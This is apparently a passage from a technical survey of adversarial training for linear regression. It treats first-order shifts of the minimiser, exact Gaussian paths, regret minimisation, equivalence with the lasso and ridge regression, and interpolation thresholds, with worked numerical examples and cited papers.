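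If the coefficients have opposite signs, D⁻¹(1, −1) = (10, −10) and each coefficient moves towards zero by about 0.080. If both are positive, D⁻¹(1, 1) = (0.526, 0.526) and each moves by about 0.0042. The first shift is 19 times the second, although the adversary, the radius and the noise are the same.

The factor of 19 is the ratio of the two eigenvalues of H, 3.8 and 0.2. When the coefficients have opposite signs, the model predicts from the difference between two nearly identical features. That difference has a variance of only 0.2, so shrinking both coefficients hardly changes the predictions but reduces ‖w‖₁ as fast as it does when the signs are equal. With equal signs, the model uses the sum of the features, whose variance is 3.8, so even slight shrinkage noticeably affects the fit.

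A bound that uses only the length of g (2.26) and the smallest eigenvalue of H gives 0.113 for the length of the shift in both cases, but the actual lengths are 0.113 and 0.0059. If the two coefficients are equal in size, an ℓ2 attack would divide all the shifts by √2, and the ratio of the two lengths would still be 19.

For coefficients of size 1 and normally distributed features, we can also minimise the adversarial risk exactly. The table compares the exact shift of each coefficient towards zero with the shift given by the formula.

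| ε | Opposite signs, formula | Opposite signs, exact | Equal signs, formula | Equal signs, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0798 | 0.0805 | 0.00420 | 0.00424 |
| 0.05 | 0.399 | 0.416 | 0.0210 | 0.0219 |
| 0.1 | 0.798 | 0.865 | 0.0420 | 0.0453 |

The formula is about 1% too low at ε = 0.01 and about 8% too low at ε = 0.1, where the coefficients with opposite signs have already shrunk most of the way to zero. At ε = 0.2 the formula would move those coefficients past zero, but in the exact solution they stop at zero.

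### Coefficients that start at zero

Under an ℓ∞ attack the penalty contains ‖w‖₁, which has a kink wherever a coefficient is zero. Bartl and colleagues note that their theorem still holds for this attack if no clean coefficient is zero. Xie and Huo also cover the remaining case. Instead of solving a linear equation for the shift, they minimise a quadratic function with an absolute value for each coefficient that starts at zero. If εu is the shift, then for linear regression with symmetric, independent noise u minimises

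uᵀDu + 2·mean|r|·(Σ over non-zero w_j of sign(w_j)u_j + Σ over zero w_j of |u_j|)

Let the true coefficients be 1 and 0, with everything else as in the previous example. The solution is u = (−0.798, 0), so the first coefficient falls by 0.008 and the second stays exactly at zero. If we ignored the kink and put sign(0) = 0 into the ordinary formula, the first coefficient would fall by 0.042 and the second would rise to 0.038. The kink therefore reduces the first coefficient's shift to about a fifth of what the ordinary formula gives.

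### How small the radius has to be

The exact penalty for linear regression also contains the term ε²‖w‖∗², which the first-order formula omits. Omitting it is reasonable as long as ε‖w‖∗, the most the adversary can change a prediction, is small compared with a typical residual.

Suppose the noise in the correlated example has a standard deviation of 0.01 instead of 1, with true coefficients 1 and −1 and ε still 0.01. The adversary can now change predictions by 0.02, more than twice the mean absolute residual. The formula gives a shift of 0.00080 per coefficient, but the exact shift is 0.00108. The formula's error is about 26%, compared with 1% at the same radius with the noisier data. The range of radii in which the formula is accurate shrinks to zero as the noise goes to zero.

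At a flat minimum such as the quartic's, where H is zero, the formula doesn't apply at any radius.

### What the shift costs and what it saves

Near θ_0 the clean risk is almost quadratic, so a shift of Δ raises it by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. Inserting Δ = −εH⁻¹g gives

R_0(θ_ε) − R_0(θ_0) ≈ ½ε²gᵀH⁻¹g

The displacement is proportional to ε, but the resulting increase in clean risk is proportional to ε², because θ_0 minimises the clean risk and the gradient there is zero.

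The benefit of the shift is equally small. For a small shift Δ, the adversarial risk is about R_ε(θ_0) + εg·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ. At the minimiser, the middle term, which is the change in the penalty, equals −ε²gᵀH⁻¹g, and the last term, which is the increase in clean risk, equals ½ε²gᵀH⁻¹g. The adversarial risk therefore falls by ½ε²gᵀH⁻¹g, which to leading order is the same amount by which the clean risk rises.

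In the correlated example with coefficients of size 1 and ε = 0.01, the clean risk at θ_0 is 1 and the adversarial risk is 1.0323. When the coefficients have opposite signs, moving from θ_0 to θ_ε raises the clean risk by 0.0013 and lowers the adversarial risk by 0.0013, to 1.0310. When they have equal signs, both changes are about 0.00007. The ratio between the two increases in clean risk is again 19, rather than the square of 19, because the longer shift runs along the direction in which the clean risk is flattest.

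These savings are small compared with the penalty of 0.0323 at θ_0. Retraining removes about 4% of that penalty in the first case and 0.2% in the second. Dividing ε by ten would divide both percentages by about ten. Bartl and colleagues state the general result for Wasserstein adversaries, which is that optimising over all parameters brings no first-order gain over choosing among clean minimisers. They compare it to the envelope theorem, a standard result in economics and optimisation. Under that theorem, when a problem changes slightly, its best value changes at the same first-order rate as if the decision had stayed fixed.

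So at small radii, adversarial training removes very little of the adversarial risk. It reduces the risk noticeably only if the radius is large enough for the ε² term to matter, or if gᵀH⁻¹g is large, as it is when the adversary pushes along a flat direction.

### Second-order expansions

The gain from moving is of order ε², so it is comparable in size to terms that the first-order penalty leaves out. For p above 2, Bartl and colleagues give an upper bound on the next term in the worst-case risk. The bound depends on the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input.

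Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, turns the bound into an equality under stronger conditions and constructs expansions of any order. Let T(x) be the shift of a point x under the first-order attack, divided by ε. For an ordinary average loss with a one-dimensional input, the second-order term is

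½ε² · average of (∂²ℓ/∂x²)·T(x)²

An attack that follows the initial slope of the loss increases the loss by more than the first-order estimate if the loss curves upwards along the way, and by less if it curves downwards. In a numerical example by Sauldubois, the first-order approximation differs clearly from the true worst-case value once the radius exceeds 0.25, while the second-order approximation remains close.

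The conditions exclude much of machine learning. The data distribution must have no point masses, which rules out a finite training sample. Also, p must be finite, and the input gradient must stay away from zero. For an average loss, Sauldubois also assumes a form of strong concavity in the input, but the squared and logistic losses of a linear model are convex in the input. The exact penalty for linear regression still has the same form, since its second-order term ε²‖w‖∗² is ε² times half the curvature of the squared loss along the attack. This follows from direct algebra, not from the theorem.

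Sauldubois expands the worst-case value, not the position of the minimiser, but in the correlated example we can find the second-order term of the displacement by hand. The coefficients start at 1 and −1, and each moves towards zero by about 7.98ε + 7.27ε². At ε = 0.1 this gives a displacement of 0.871, much closer to the exact 0.865 than the first-order estimate of 0.798.

### Minimising regret instead of risk

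The first-order shift comes from minimising the worst-case risk. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, instead minimise the largest regret over all distributions within Wasserstein distance ε. The regret of θ under a distribution Q is its expected loss under Q minus the lowest expected loss that any parameter achieves under Q. A distribution that is bad for every parameter adds to the worst-case risk, but it adds to the regret of θ only if another parameter has a lower expected loss under it.

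Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that if the clean minimiser is unique, H is positive definite and the loss is smooth enough, the regret minimiser moves by only o(ε) as ε goes to zero, so it has no first-order shift. The worst-case regret is of order ε².

A symmetry explains this. If the adversary shifts the data in some pattern and the best parameter moves to θ_0 + εv, then reversing every shift uses the same budget and moves the best parameter to about θ_0 − εv. The best parameters for the distributions in the ball therefore lie symmetrically around θ_0. To leading order, regret is a squared distance from these parameters, measured with H, so the largest regret is smallest at the centre, θ_0. The worst-case risk has no such symmetry, because only one of the two opposite shifts raises the loss.

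For the loss θ² − 2θx, the worst-case risk and the worst-case regret have different minimisers. The clean minimiser is the mean of x, say 1. An adversary with radius 0.1 can move the mean to anything between 0.9 and 1.1. The worst case for a positive θ is 0.9, so minimising the worst-case risk gives θ = 0.9. The regret of θ when the mean is m is (θ − m)², and its maximum over the interval is smallest at θ = 1, where it equals 0.01. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that the clean minimiser has the smallest worst-case regret at every radius if the loss is jointly quadratic in parameters and data, strictly convex in the parameters, and p is at least 2. That exact result doesn't cover linear regression with squared loss, because the loss multiplies the weights by the inputs before squaring.

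A regret minimiser that stays at θ_0 is no more robust in the ordinary sense than the clean model, since it has the same adversarial risk. By the calculation above, minimising the adversarial risk instead would lower it by only ½ε²gᵀH⁻¹g.

With a kinked loss or a large radius, minimising regret can move the solution further than minimising risk. Fiechtner and Blanchet give the example of a newspaper seller who buys copies at 0.1, sells them at 2 and faces demand with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. The clean solution, computed from 1,000 simulated demands, is to order 116.6 copies. At a 2-Wasserstein radius of 10, minimising the worst-case risk lowers the order to 111.5, while minimising the worst-case regret raises it to 125.5, because a missed sale costs much more than an unsold copy.

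## Linear regression from zero radius to zero coefficients

The first-order formula describes the minimiser only when the radius is small. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, we can compute the minimiser at every radius from ε = 0, where it is the clean minimiser, to the radius at which adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero.

### The adversarial risk for Gaussian inputs

Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the target is θ_0·x plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The true coefficients θ_0 have Euclidean length 1, the adversary uses an ℓ2 attack, and the sample is large enough to replace averages with expectations. The clean minimiser is then θ_0. The residuals of any other model θ are normal with variance ‖θ − θ_0‖² + σ², so their mean absolute value is c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 times their standard deviation. The exact penalty for linear regression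 therefore gives

R_ε(θ) = ‖θ − θ_0‖² + σ² + 2εc‖θ‖√(‖θ − θ_0‖² + σ²) + ε²‖θ‖²

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives this formula. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) gives a noiseless version for any attack norm.

Among all models of a given length, the one that points along θ_0 is closest to θ_0 and so has the lowest risk. The adversarial minimiser is therefore (1 − d)θ_0 for some d between 0 and 1, and only d remains to be found:

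R_ε = d² + σ² + 2εc(1 − d)√(d² + σ²) + ε²(1 − d)²

Here the displacement in parameters, the fraction of their length that the coefficients lose, and the root mean square change in the predictions all equal d. The angle between the two minimisers is zero until the coefficients vanish.

The adversarial risk is convex because it is an average of maxima of convex functions. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020) state this in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, though Scetbon and Dohmatob describe the risk as non-convex. Because the risk is convex, we can find its minimum where the slope changes sign.

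### The path without label noise

With σ = 0 the risk is quadratic in d, and its slope at d = 0 is 2ε(c − ε). For ε up to c the slope is not negative, so shrinking the coefficients cannot help and d = 0. Beyond c, setting the slope to zero gives

d = (ε² − cε)/(1 − 2cε + ε²)

This reaches 1 at ε = 1/c ≈ 1.25. The two minimisers are thus identical up to a radius of 0.80, and the coefficients then shrink to zero between 0.80 and 1.25 and stay there beyond that. Xing and colleagues derived this path, and their simulations with ten coefficients and 10,000 observations matched the predicted risks.

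At ε = 1 the formula gives d = 1/2. The true coefficients have an adversarial risk of 1 at this radius, all of it due to the attack. A model with all coefficients at zero also has a risk of 1, because it ignores the inputs. The model halfway between them has a lower adversarial risk, 0.90, and a clean risk of 0.25.

The minimiser follows a different path under a 2-Wasserstein adversary. The adversarial risk in this example is then (d + ε(1 − d))². Because the bracket is linear in d, the minimiser stays at θ_0 for every ε below 1 and jumps to zero as ε passes 1. Scetbon and Dohmatob use this simpler risk as a substitute for the pointwise one. They prove that its minimiser has a pointwise adversarial risk at most 1.1124 times the lowest possible. The example attains that factor at ε = 1, where it equals 1/0.90.

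### Why label noise matters

The true coefficients θ_0 fit noiseless data perfectly, and moving a distance d away from them creates residuals proportional to d. The term of the adversary's penalty that contains the absolute residuals therefore has a kink at θ_0. As the coefficients shrink from θ_0, this term rises at a rate of 2εc, while the penalty's other term, ε²‖θ‖², falls at a rate of 2ε². The minimiser therefore stays at θ_0 as long as ε is below c. The curvature of the clean risk doesn't affect this condition, because it contributes only a d² term, which is negligible for small d.

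Label noise smooths the kink at d = 0. The mean absolute residual becomes c√(d² + σ²), which is flat there, so a small move barely increases it. The slope of the risk at d = 0 is −2ε(cσ + ε), which is negative at every positive radius, so the minimiser moves as soon as the radius exceeds zero. At small radii d is about cσε, as the first-order formula predicts. For σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the prediction is 0.040 and the exact value is 0.043.

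The table gives the exact d for four noise levels.

| Radius | σ = 0 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.083 |
| ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0.069 | 0.271 | 0.483 |
| ε = 1 | 0.5 | 0.534 | 0.825 | 1 |
| Radius at which d reaches 1 | 1.253 | 1.247 | 1.121 | 0.886 |

At ε = 0.5, adversarial training leaves the coefficients unchanged when there is no noise, but shortens them by almost half when σ = 1. When there is very little noise, the kink from the noiseless case still holds the minimiser nearly in place. For a fixed radius ε below c, d is approximately σε/√(c² − ε²) as σ goes to zero, so the displacement shrinks in proportion to the noise. For σ = 0.001 and ε = 0.5, it is only 0.0008.

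Xing and colleagues measure risk against the noise-free target θ_0·x, which is why their path has a flat stretch. They remark that the risk measured against noisy targets has similar properties. With noisy targets, the coefficients still shrink towards zero, but the flat stretch disappears. In practice σ includes everything the linear model doesn't explain, such as the effects of missing variables, so real regressions rarely have a flat stretch unless they have more coefficients than examples.

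### Correlated inputs and other attacks

Let D again be the average of xxᵀ. For correlated Gaussian inputs without noise, Xing and colleagues prove that the minimiser stays at θ_0 up to the radius

ε₋ = c‖θ_0‖/√(θ_0ᵀD⁻¹θ_0)

and is zero from the radius

ε₊ = √(θ_0ᵀD²θ_0)/(c√(θ_0ᵀDθ_0))

For radii between ε₋ and ε₊, the minimiser equals the ridge regression solution (D + λI)⁻¹Dθ_0. The weight λ rises from zero at ε₋ to infinity at ε₊, and the coefficients shrink first along the directions in which the inputs vary least.

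The lower threshold also comes from the kink. Moving the coefficients along a direction v creates residuals of typical size √(vᵀDv), so the kink is weak in directions where the inputs vary little. In an example with two features, the correlation is 0.9 and the coefficients are equal in size. If the coefficients have opposite signs, the coefficient vector lies along the direction in which the inputs have variance 0.1, and the minimiser starts to move at ε = 0.25 and reaches zero at ε = 0.40. If they have the same sign, the variance is 1.9, and the minimiser starts to move at ε = 1.10 and reaches zero at ε = 1.73.

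The same reasoning works for ℓ∞ attacks if we use Scetbon and Dohmatob's formula for general norms. With independent standard normal features and k non-zero coefficients, the minimiser does not move for ε up to c/√k. For 100 non-zero coefficients this limit is 0.08, a tenth of the limit for an ℓ2 attack.

### When the coefficients reach zero in a real sample

For a finite sample of any kind, Ribeiro and colleagues give an exact condition for the zero solution. Setting all coefficients to zero minimises the adversarial risk if and only if

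ε ≥ ‖Σ_i y_i x_i‖ / Σ_i |y_i|

where the norm in the numerator is the attack norm. To see why, start at zero, where each residual is y_i, and introduce small coefficients v. The clean fit improves by (2/n)(Σ_i y_i x_i)·v to first order, and the adversary adds (2/n)ε‖v‖∗ Σ_i|y_i|. The condition says that the adversary's addition is at least as large as the improvement for every v.

In the Gaussian example the ratio tends to 1/(c√(1 + σ²)), which gives the last row of the table. Noise lowers this radius because it makes the targets larger without making them more predictable from the inputs.

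The ratio cannot exceed the length of the longest input, since an adversary with that radius could move every input to the origin. It is often much smaller. With 100 independent standard normal features, a typical input has length 10, but the radius at which ℓ2 adversarial training sets every coefficient to zero is at most about 1.25.

### Lasso and ridge regression

The lasso adds a multiple of ‖θ‖₁ to the clean risk, and ridge regression adds a multiple of ‖θ‖₂². Each method picks the best-fitting coefficients of a certain size, and the weight on the penalty determines that size.

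In the large-sample limit, with centred Gaussian inputs and Gaussian noise, the adversarial risk depends on θ only through the mean squared residual and ‖θ‖∗, and it increases with both. Its minimiser therefore has the smallest mean squared residual of any θ with the same ‖θ‖∗, which makes it a lasso solution under an ℓ∞ attack and a ridge solution under an ℓ2 attack.

In a finite sample, two models with the same mean squared residual can have different mean absolute residuals, so the equivalence needs a condition. Ribeiro and colleagues let s_i be the sign of the ith residual at θ_ε and assume that no residual is zero. If the signed inputs s_i x_i sum to zero, then θ_ε also minimises

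R_0(θ) + (ε‖θ‖∗ + A)²

where A is the mean absolute residual at θ_ε, held fixed. Under an ℓ∞ attack, θ_ε is then a lasso solution with weight 2ε(A + ε‖θ_ε‖₁). No formula gives this weight in advance, because it depends on the solution.

They also give a version that is easier to check. The signed inputs sum to zero if the inputs are centred, all targets are positive, and ‖θ_ε‖∗ is at most the smallest ratio of a target y_i to the norm of its input. No prediction then exceeds its target, so the residuals all have the same sign. This applies to a model without an intercept, because an intercept would fit the average target and leave residuals of both signs.

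Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the equivalence holds approximately even when these conditions fail, if the sample is large and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. Their argument treats the sign of a residual as unrelated to the input. That is reasonable when noise dominates the residuals, but shrinking the coefficients makes the residuals depend on the inputs. In the Gaussian example, the average of s_i x_i is cd/√(d² + σ²) times θ_0, which is far from zero once d is comparable to σ. The equivalence still holds in that example, but because the risk depends only on the fit and the size of the coefficients.

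Because the lasso weight contains the mean absolute residual, the radius ε can be chosen without knowing the noise level σ. The ordinary lasso needs a weight proportional to σ, which is usually unknown, to guarantee a small prediction error. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable guarantee for ℓ∞ adversarial training whenever ε exceeds three times ‖Σ_i e_i x_i‖_∞ / Σ_i |e_i|, where e_i is the noise in the ith target. Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. It depends only on the size of the inputs, the sample size and, through √(log p), the number of coefficients p.

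### Coefficient paths on the diabetes data

Ribeiro and colleagues track the coefficients in both of their papers on a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. The ten inputs are age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements, and the target measures how far the disease has progressed a year later. In the earlier paper, *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022), they solved the adversarial problem at 200 radii.

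Under an ℓ∞ attack, coefficients reach exactly zero one after another, as they do in the lasso. The later paper plots both methods' coefficients against their total size ‖θ‖₁, instead of against the radius or the lasso weight, and the two sets of curves are almost indistinguishable. The theoretical condition for equivalence holds along only part of the path, but the curves remain very similar along the rest.

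Under an ℓ2 attack, the coefficients resemble those of ridge regression until the radius becomes large. They then all drop to zero at a radius of about 10^−0.5, or 0.32, because the zero-solution condition is met at a finite radius. Ridge coefficients decay slowly and all reach zero only in the limit of an infinite penalty weight.

### Many coefficients and limited data

The Gaussian path assumes unlimited data. Javanmard and colleagues also analyse samples in which the number of examples n and the number of coefficients p grow together at a fixed ratio. Their main tool, the convex Gaussian minimax theorem, replaces the random training problem with a much simpler one that has the same limiting behaviour. From the simpler problem they derive the trained model's clean and adversarial risks on new data, which are exact in the limit.

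With unlimited data, every model with the best possible trade-off between clean and adversarial risk is a shrunken copy of θ_0. Adversarial training on limited data falls short of this trade-off but gets closer as n/p grows.

How the displacement affects clean accuracy depends on the same ratio. With plentiful data, the clean fit is close to θ_0, and moving away from it raises the clean risk on new data. With fewer examples than coefficients, Javanmard and colleagues find that adversarial training lowers that risk, because the clean fit is so noisy that shrinking it helps.

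### Reaching the minimiser by gradient descent

Ordinary training can pass through the adversarial minimiser. If the inputs are independent standard normals and gradient descent on the clean risk starts from zero with very small steps, the coefficients after training time t are (1 − e^(−t))θ_0, so they move along the same line as the adversarial minimiser. They equal θ_ε at t = log(1/d), which is 0.69 for ε = 1 without noise and about 3.1 for ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5.

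Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that for correlated inputs, stopping gradient descent at the best time still gives an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.69 of the lowest possible, provided the attack is ℓ2 and the labels are noiseless. For other attacks, early stopping can fail completely. In their counterexample, the adversary can change one feature a lot but barely change the other. A robust model would drop the first feature, which contributes little to the target, but gradient descent fits both features at the same speed.

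Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, studies stochastic gradient descent on the adversarial risk itself. Each step draws a fresh example, attacks it exactly and moves the coefficients along the negative gradient. As the number of coefficients grows, the risk and the distance to θ_ε follow curves that Sabelli computes from a system of differential equations.

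For Gaussian least squares, the average step is a step of ridge regression with changing settings. Let q be the length of the coefficients divided by the root mean squared residual, and let η be the learning rate, the number that scales each step. The attack multiplies the learning rate by 1 + εcq and adds a ridge penalty with weight

λ = (ε² + εc/q)/(1 + εcq)

When the coefficients are small and the fit is poor, q is small and the ridge penalty is strong. As the fit improves, the penalty weakens and the effective learning rate rises.

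Sabelli recovers Xing and colleagues' thresholds for noiseless labels by letting η go to zero. The two minimisers coincide if and only if ε is at most ε₋, and Sabelli's version also allows directions in which the inputs do not vary. With many features this condition can be very strict, because a few directions with tiny variance are enough to make ε₋ small. Sabelli considers inputs whose variance in the jth of p directions is (j/p)^α. If α = 2, p = 1,000 and θ_0 is spread equally over the directions, ε₋ is 0.02, compared with 0.80 when all the variances are 1.

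The learning rate affects where training ends. In clean least squares without noise, any constant learning rate below a fixed limit brings the coefficients steadily closer to θ_0, because the residuals vanish there and the steps shrink. Under attack, the examples keep non-zero residuals even at θ_ε, so the steps stay large and overshoot. Sabelli proves that the largest learning rate that still brings the coefficients closer to θ_ε falls to zero as they approach it, so no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress all the way.

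If q settles during training, as it does in Sabelli's simulations, the coefficients end up fluctuating around a ridge solution whose weight λ depends on the learning rate η. This weight is positive even when ε is below ε₋. For independent standard normal inputs, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.1, Sabelli's equation for q gives λ ≈ 0.030. This learning rate is a twentieth of the limit for clean training. The average coefficients are then 2.9% shorter than θ_0, with random fluctuations of about 4% of the length of θ_0. The adversarial minimiser at this radius is θ_0 itself, so the learning rate causes the entire displacement, and gradually reducing η to zero would remove it.

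Sabelli also compares two idealised rules for changing the learning rate. At each step, the Polyak rule minimises the distance to θ_ε, and exact line search minimises the adversarial risk. Both require information that a practitioner lacks, such as θ_0. When the variances of the inputs differ widely and the remaining error lies in the low-variance directions, line search takes much smaller steps than the Polyak rule. The difference in step size is largest at radii below ε₋, where the effective ridge penalty fades as training proceeds. At larger radii, the penalty adds the same curvature in every direction, which makes the step sizes more similar.

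## Several clean minimisers: jumps at arbitrarily small radius

When the clean risk has several minimisers, as in a linear model with more weights than examples, ordinary training ends at one of them. The adversarial penalty differs between them and may be lower at another, so even a very weak adversary can move the minimiser a long way from the one that ordinary training found.

### How a weak adversary breaks a tie

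Let θ_0 be any clean minimiser, θ_ε the adversarial minimiser at radius ε, and P_ε(θ) the adversarial penalty at that radius. The adversarial risk is no higher at θ_ε than at θ_0, and the clean risk is no lower, so P_ε(θ_ε) ≤ P_ε(θ_0). The clean risk at θ_ε exceeds the minimum by at most P_ε(θ_0), which tends to zero as ε does. If θ_ε stays bounded, it therefore approaches the clean minimisers with the smallest penalty as the radius shrinks.

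*Optimized variance estimation under interference and complex experimental designs* (2021) proves a general result of this kind for convex functions. If we minimise f + δg and let the weight δ go to zero, the solutions converge to the minimiser of g among the minimisers of f. The result assumes that g is strictly convex, so that there is only one such point. The ℓ1 norm is not strictly convex, so an ℓ∞ adversary can leave several clean minimisers tied. For a single example with x = (1, 1) and y = 1, all weights (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1 fit the example and have ℓ1 norm 1. They are all adversarial minimisers at every radius below 1.

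In linear regression, all clean minimisers make the same predictions on the training data, so they have the same residuals. The exact penalty therefore differs between them only through the dual norm, and adversarial training with a small radius favours those with the smallest dual norm. If the minimisers fit every example exactly, the residuals are zero and the penalty reduces to ε²‖w‖∗².

### A single data point

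A model fits the single example x = (2, 1), y = 1 whenever its weights satisfy 2w_1 + w_2 = 1, which is a line in the plane of weights. Gradient descent from zero moves only along x, because the gradient of the loss is always a multiple of x. It ends at (0.4, 0.2), the point on the line nearest to the origin.

Against an ℓ∞ adversary the risk is

R_ε(w) = (|1 − 2w_1 − w_2| + ε(|w_1| + |w_2|))²

A model with ℓ1 norm t can predict at most 2t, by putting all its weight on the first feature. We therefore only have to minimise |1 − 2t| + εt. The slope is ε − 2 for t below 1/2 and ε + 2 above. For every ε between 0 and 2, the minimum is at t = 1/2, which gives the weights (0.5, 0). When ε is greater than 2, both weights are zero.

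The adversarial minimiser is thus 0.224 away from the gradient descent solution at both ε = 1 and ε = 0.000001. Its distance to the set of clean minimisers is zero, because (0.5, 0) also fits the example. The two models make the same prediction on the training data but can differ elsewhere. For the input (1, −2), the gradient descent solution predicts 0 and the adversarial one predicts 0.5.

An ℓ2 attack causes no jump, because gradient descent has already found the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm. An ℓ1 attack, whose dual norm is ℓ∞, selects a third interpolator.

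| Attack | Adversarial minimiser at small ε | Distance from (0.4, 0.2) | Radius at which the weights drop to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.5, 0) | 0.224 | 2 |
| ℓ2 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0 | 2.236 |
| ℓ1 | (0.333, 0.333) | 0.149 | 3 |

The size of the jump also depends on the algorithm and starting point we use for ordinary training. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) notes that Adam and SignSGD select the interpolator with the smallest ℓ∞ norm in various settings. SignSGD changes every weight by the same amount at each step, so from zero it ends at (0.333, 0.333) in this example. An ℓ1 adversary then causes no jump, and an ℓ∞ adversary causes a jump of 0.373. Gradient descent from (−1, 3) does not move, because those weights already fit the example, and they are 3.35 away from (0.5, 0).

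Adversarial training by gradient descent may take a very long time to complete the jump. At ε = 0.01, the adversarial risk is 0.000036 at (0.4, 0.2) and 0.000025 at (0.5, 0), so moving from the first point to the second lowers the risk very little. Suppose we run gradient descent on the ℓ∞ adversarial risk from zero with very small steps, and measure training time as the step size times the number of steps. After a time of about 0.5, the model fits the example and is close to (0.4, 0.2). It then moves along the line of interpolators at a speed proportional to ε², and reaches (0.5, 0) only after a time of about 0.456/ε², or roughly 4,600. A run that stops much earlier shows almost no displacement.

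A little weight decay turns the jump into a fast but continuous movement. If we add 0.0001‖w‖₂² to both risks, the only clean minimiser is very close to (0.4, 0.2). As ε rises from 0 to 0.01, the adversarial minimiser moves from there to (0.5, 0), passing through about (0.43, 0.14) at ε = 0.005. Making the clean minimiser unique therefore doesn't prevent a large movement at a small radius.

### The radius up to which the model interpolates

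Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training stays at an interpolator up to a positive radius in every linear regression with n linearly independent inputs and more than n weights. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and let ŵ be the interpolator with the smallest dual norm. To find the radius, solve the problem

maximise α·y over all α with ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1

where the norm is the attack norm. This is the dual of the problem that defines ŵ, and its maximum equals ‖ŵ‖∗. If α̂ is its solution, the threshold is

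ε̄ = 1/(n · max_i |α̂_i|)

Their Theorem 1 states that ŵ minimises the adversarial risk at a radius ε > 0 if and only if ε ≤ ε̄. If the dual problem has several solutions, α̂ must be the one with the smallest maximum absolute entry. In the example with x = (2, 1), α̂ is 1/2 for an ℓ∞ attack and 1/√5 for an ℓ2 attack, so the thresholds are 2 and √5.

Each α̂_i is the rate at which ‖ŵ‖∗ changes with the target y_i. Leaving a small residual r on example i can lower the dual norm by about |α̂_i|r. This lowers the attacked residual of every example by ε|α̂_i|r, or nε|α̂_i|r in total, but adds r to the residual of example i. Fitting every example exactly is therefore best as long as nε|α̂_i| is at most 1 for every i.

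Ribeiro and colleagues prove the theorem with subgradients, which generalise slopes to functions with kinks. The "if" part also follows from two simple inequalities. Take any weights w, with residuals r_i and mean absolute residual m. Then

‖ŵ‖∗ = α̂·y = (Xᵀα̂)·w + α̂·r ≤ ‖w‖∗ + m/ε̄

because Xᵀα̂ has attack norm at most 1 and no entry of α̂ exceeds 1/(nε̄) in size. And since the mean of squares is at least the square of the mean,

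√R_ε(w) ≥ m + ε‖w‖∗

If ε ≤ ε̄, the right-hand side is at least ε(m/ε̄ + ‖w‖∗), which is at least ε‖ŵ‖∗. Since ε‖ŵ‖∗ = √R_ε(ŵ), no w has a lower adversarial risk than ŵ. If ε < ε̄, equality requires m = 0, so every adversarial minimiser is an interpolator.

For the "only if" part, suppose that ŵ minimises the adversarial risk and is not zero. Each absolute residual has a kink at zero, where its slope can take any value ρ_i between −1 and 1. At the minimum of a convex function, some choice of slopes adds up to zero, which here means

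εg = (1/n) Σ_i ρ_i x_i

for some subgradient g of the dual norm at ŵ. Now set α_i = ρ_i/(nε), so that Xᵀα = g. Every subgradient of the dual norm at ŵ has attack norm at most 1 and satisfies g·ŵ = ‖ŵ‖∗. So α solves the dual problem, and none of its entries exceeds 1/(nε) in size. It follows that ε ≤ ε̄.

A dataset of two examples shows what happens above the threshold ε̄. The inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the targets are 1 and 2, and the attack is ℓ2. Then ŵ = (1, 2, 0), α̂ = (0.447, 0.894) and ε̄ = 0.559. At ε = 0.6 the model still fits the first example exactly but predicts 1.85 for the second, which has the larger entry in α̂. At ε = 0.745 all the weights reach zero.

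The threshold is at most the mean absolute target divided by ‖ŵ‖∗, so it is small whenever only large weights can fit the data. For example, if we change the second input to (1, 0.01, 0), the model must fit very different targets from nearly identical inputs. The interpolator becomes (1, 100, 0), and the threshold falls to 0.005.

Other areas of optimisation have similar thresholds. For linear programs, *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (2025) describes how a sufficiently small regulariser still gives an exact solution of the original problem. Finding that threshold requires solving the original problem first, just as computing ε̄ requires α̂. *Solution Paths of Variational Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems* (2018) calls the phenomenon exact penalisation.

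### Why ridge regression and the lasso interpolate only in the limit

Ridge regression and the lasso also approach minimum-norm interpolators as their penalty weight λ goes to zero, but they do not reach them at any positive λ. With the single example x = (2, 1), ridge regression leaves a residual of λ/(5 + λ) and the lasso one of λ/4. At λ = 0.04 these are 0.008 and 0.01. The squared residual is flat at zero, so a small residual adds almost nothing to the objective and allows a slightly smaller norm. Under attack, the kink that held the minimiser in place in the noiseless Gaussian example makes even a tiny residual add more to the loss than the smaller norm removes.

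Ribeiro and colleagues compared adversarial training with ridge regression and the lasso on simulated data with 60 training examples and 200 independent normal features. They solved each problem for a range of radii or penalty weights and repeated this on five random datasets. The training error of ridge regression and the lasso declined gradually as the penalty weight fell, but that of adversarial training dropped abruptly to zero at the computed threshold ε̄, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. In the earlier version of the paper, they found the same drop when they predicted a trait of 252 wheat lines from 16,000 positions in the genome.

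They explain the abruptness using a single data point, for which the prediction jumps between 0 and the target. With several data points the change is usually more gradual. If the entries of α̂ differ in size, the inequalities above imply that every minimiser at ε̄ interpolates the data, so the residuals shrink continuously to zero as ε falls towards ε̄. Below ε̄ they stay exactly zero, unlike the residuals of ridge regression.

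In the simulations with 60 examples, adding features raised the threshold. More features give the model more ways to fit the data with small weights.

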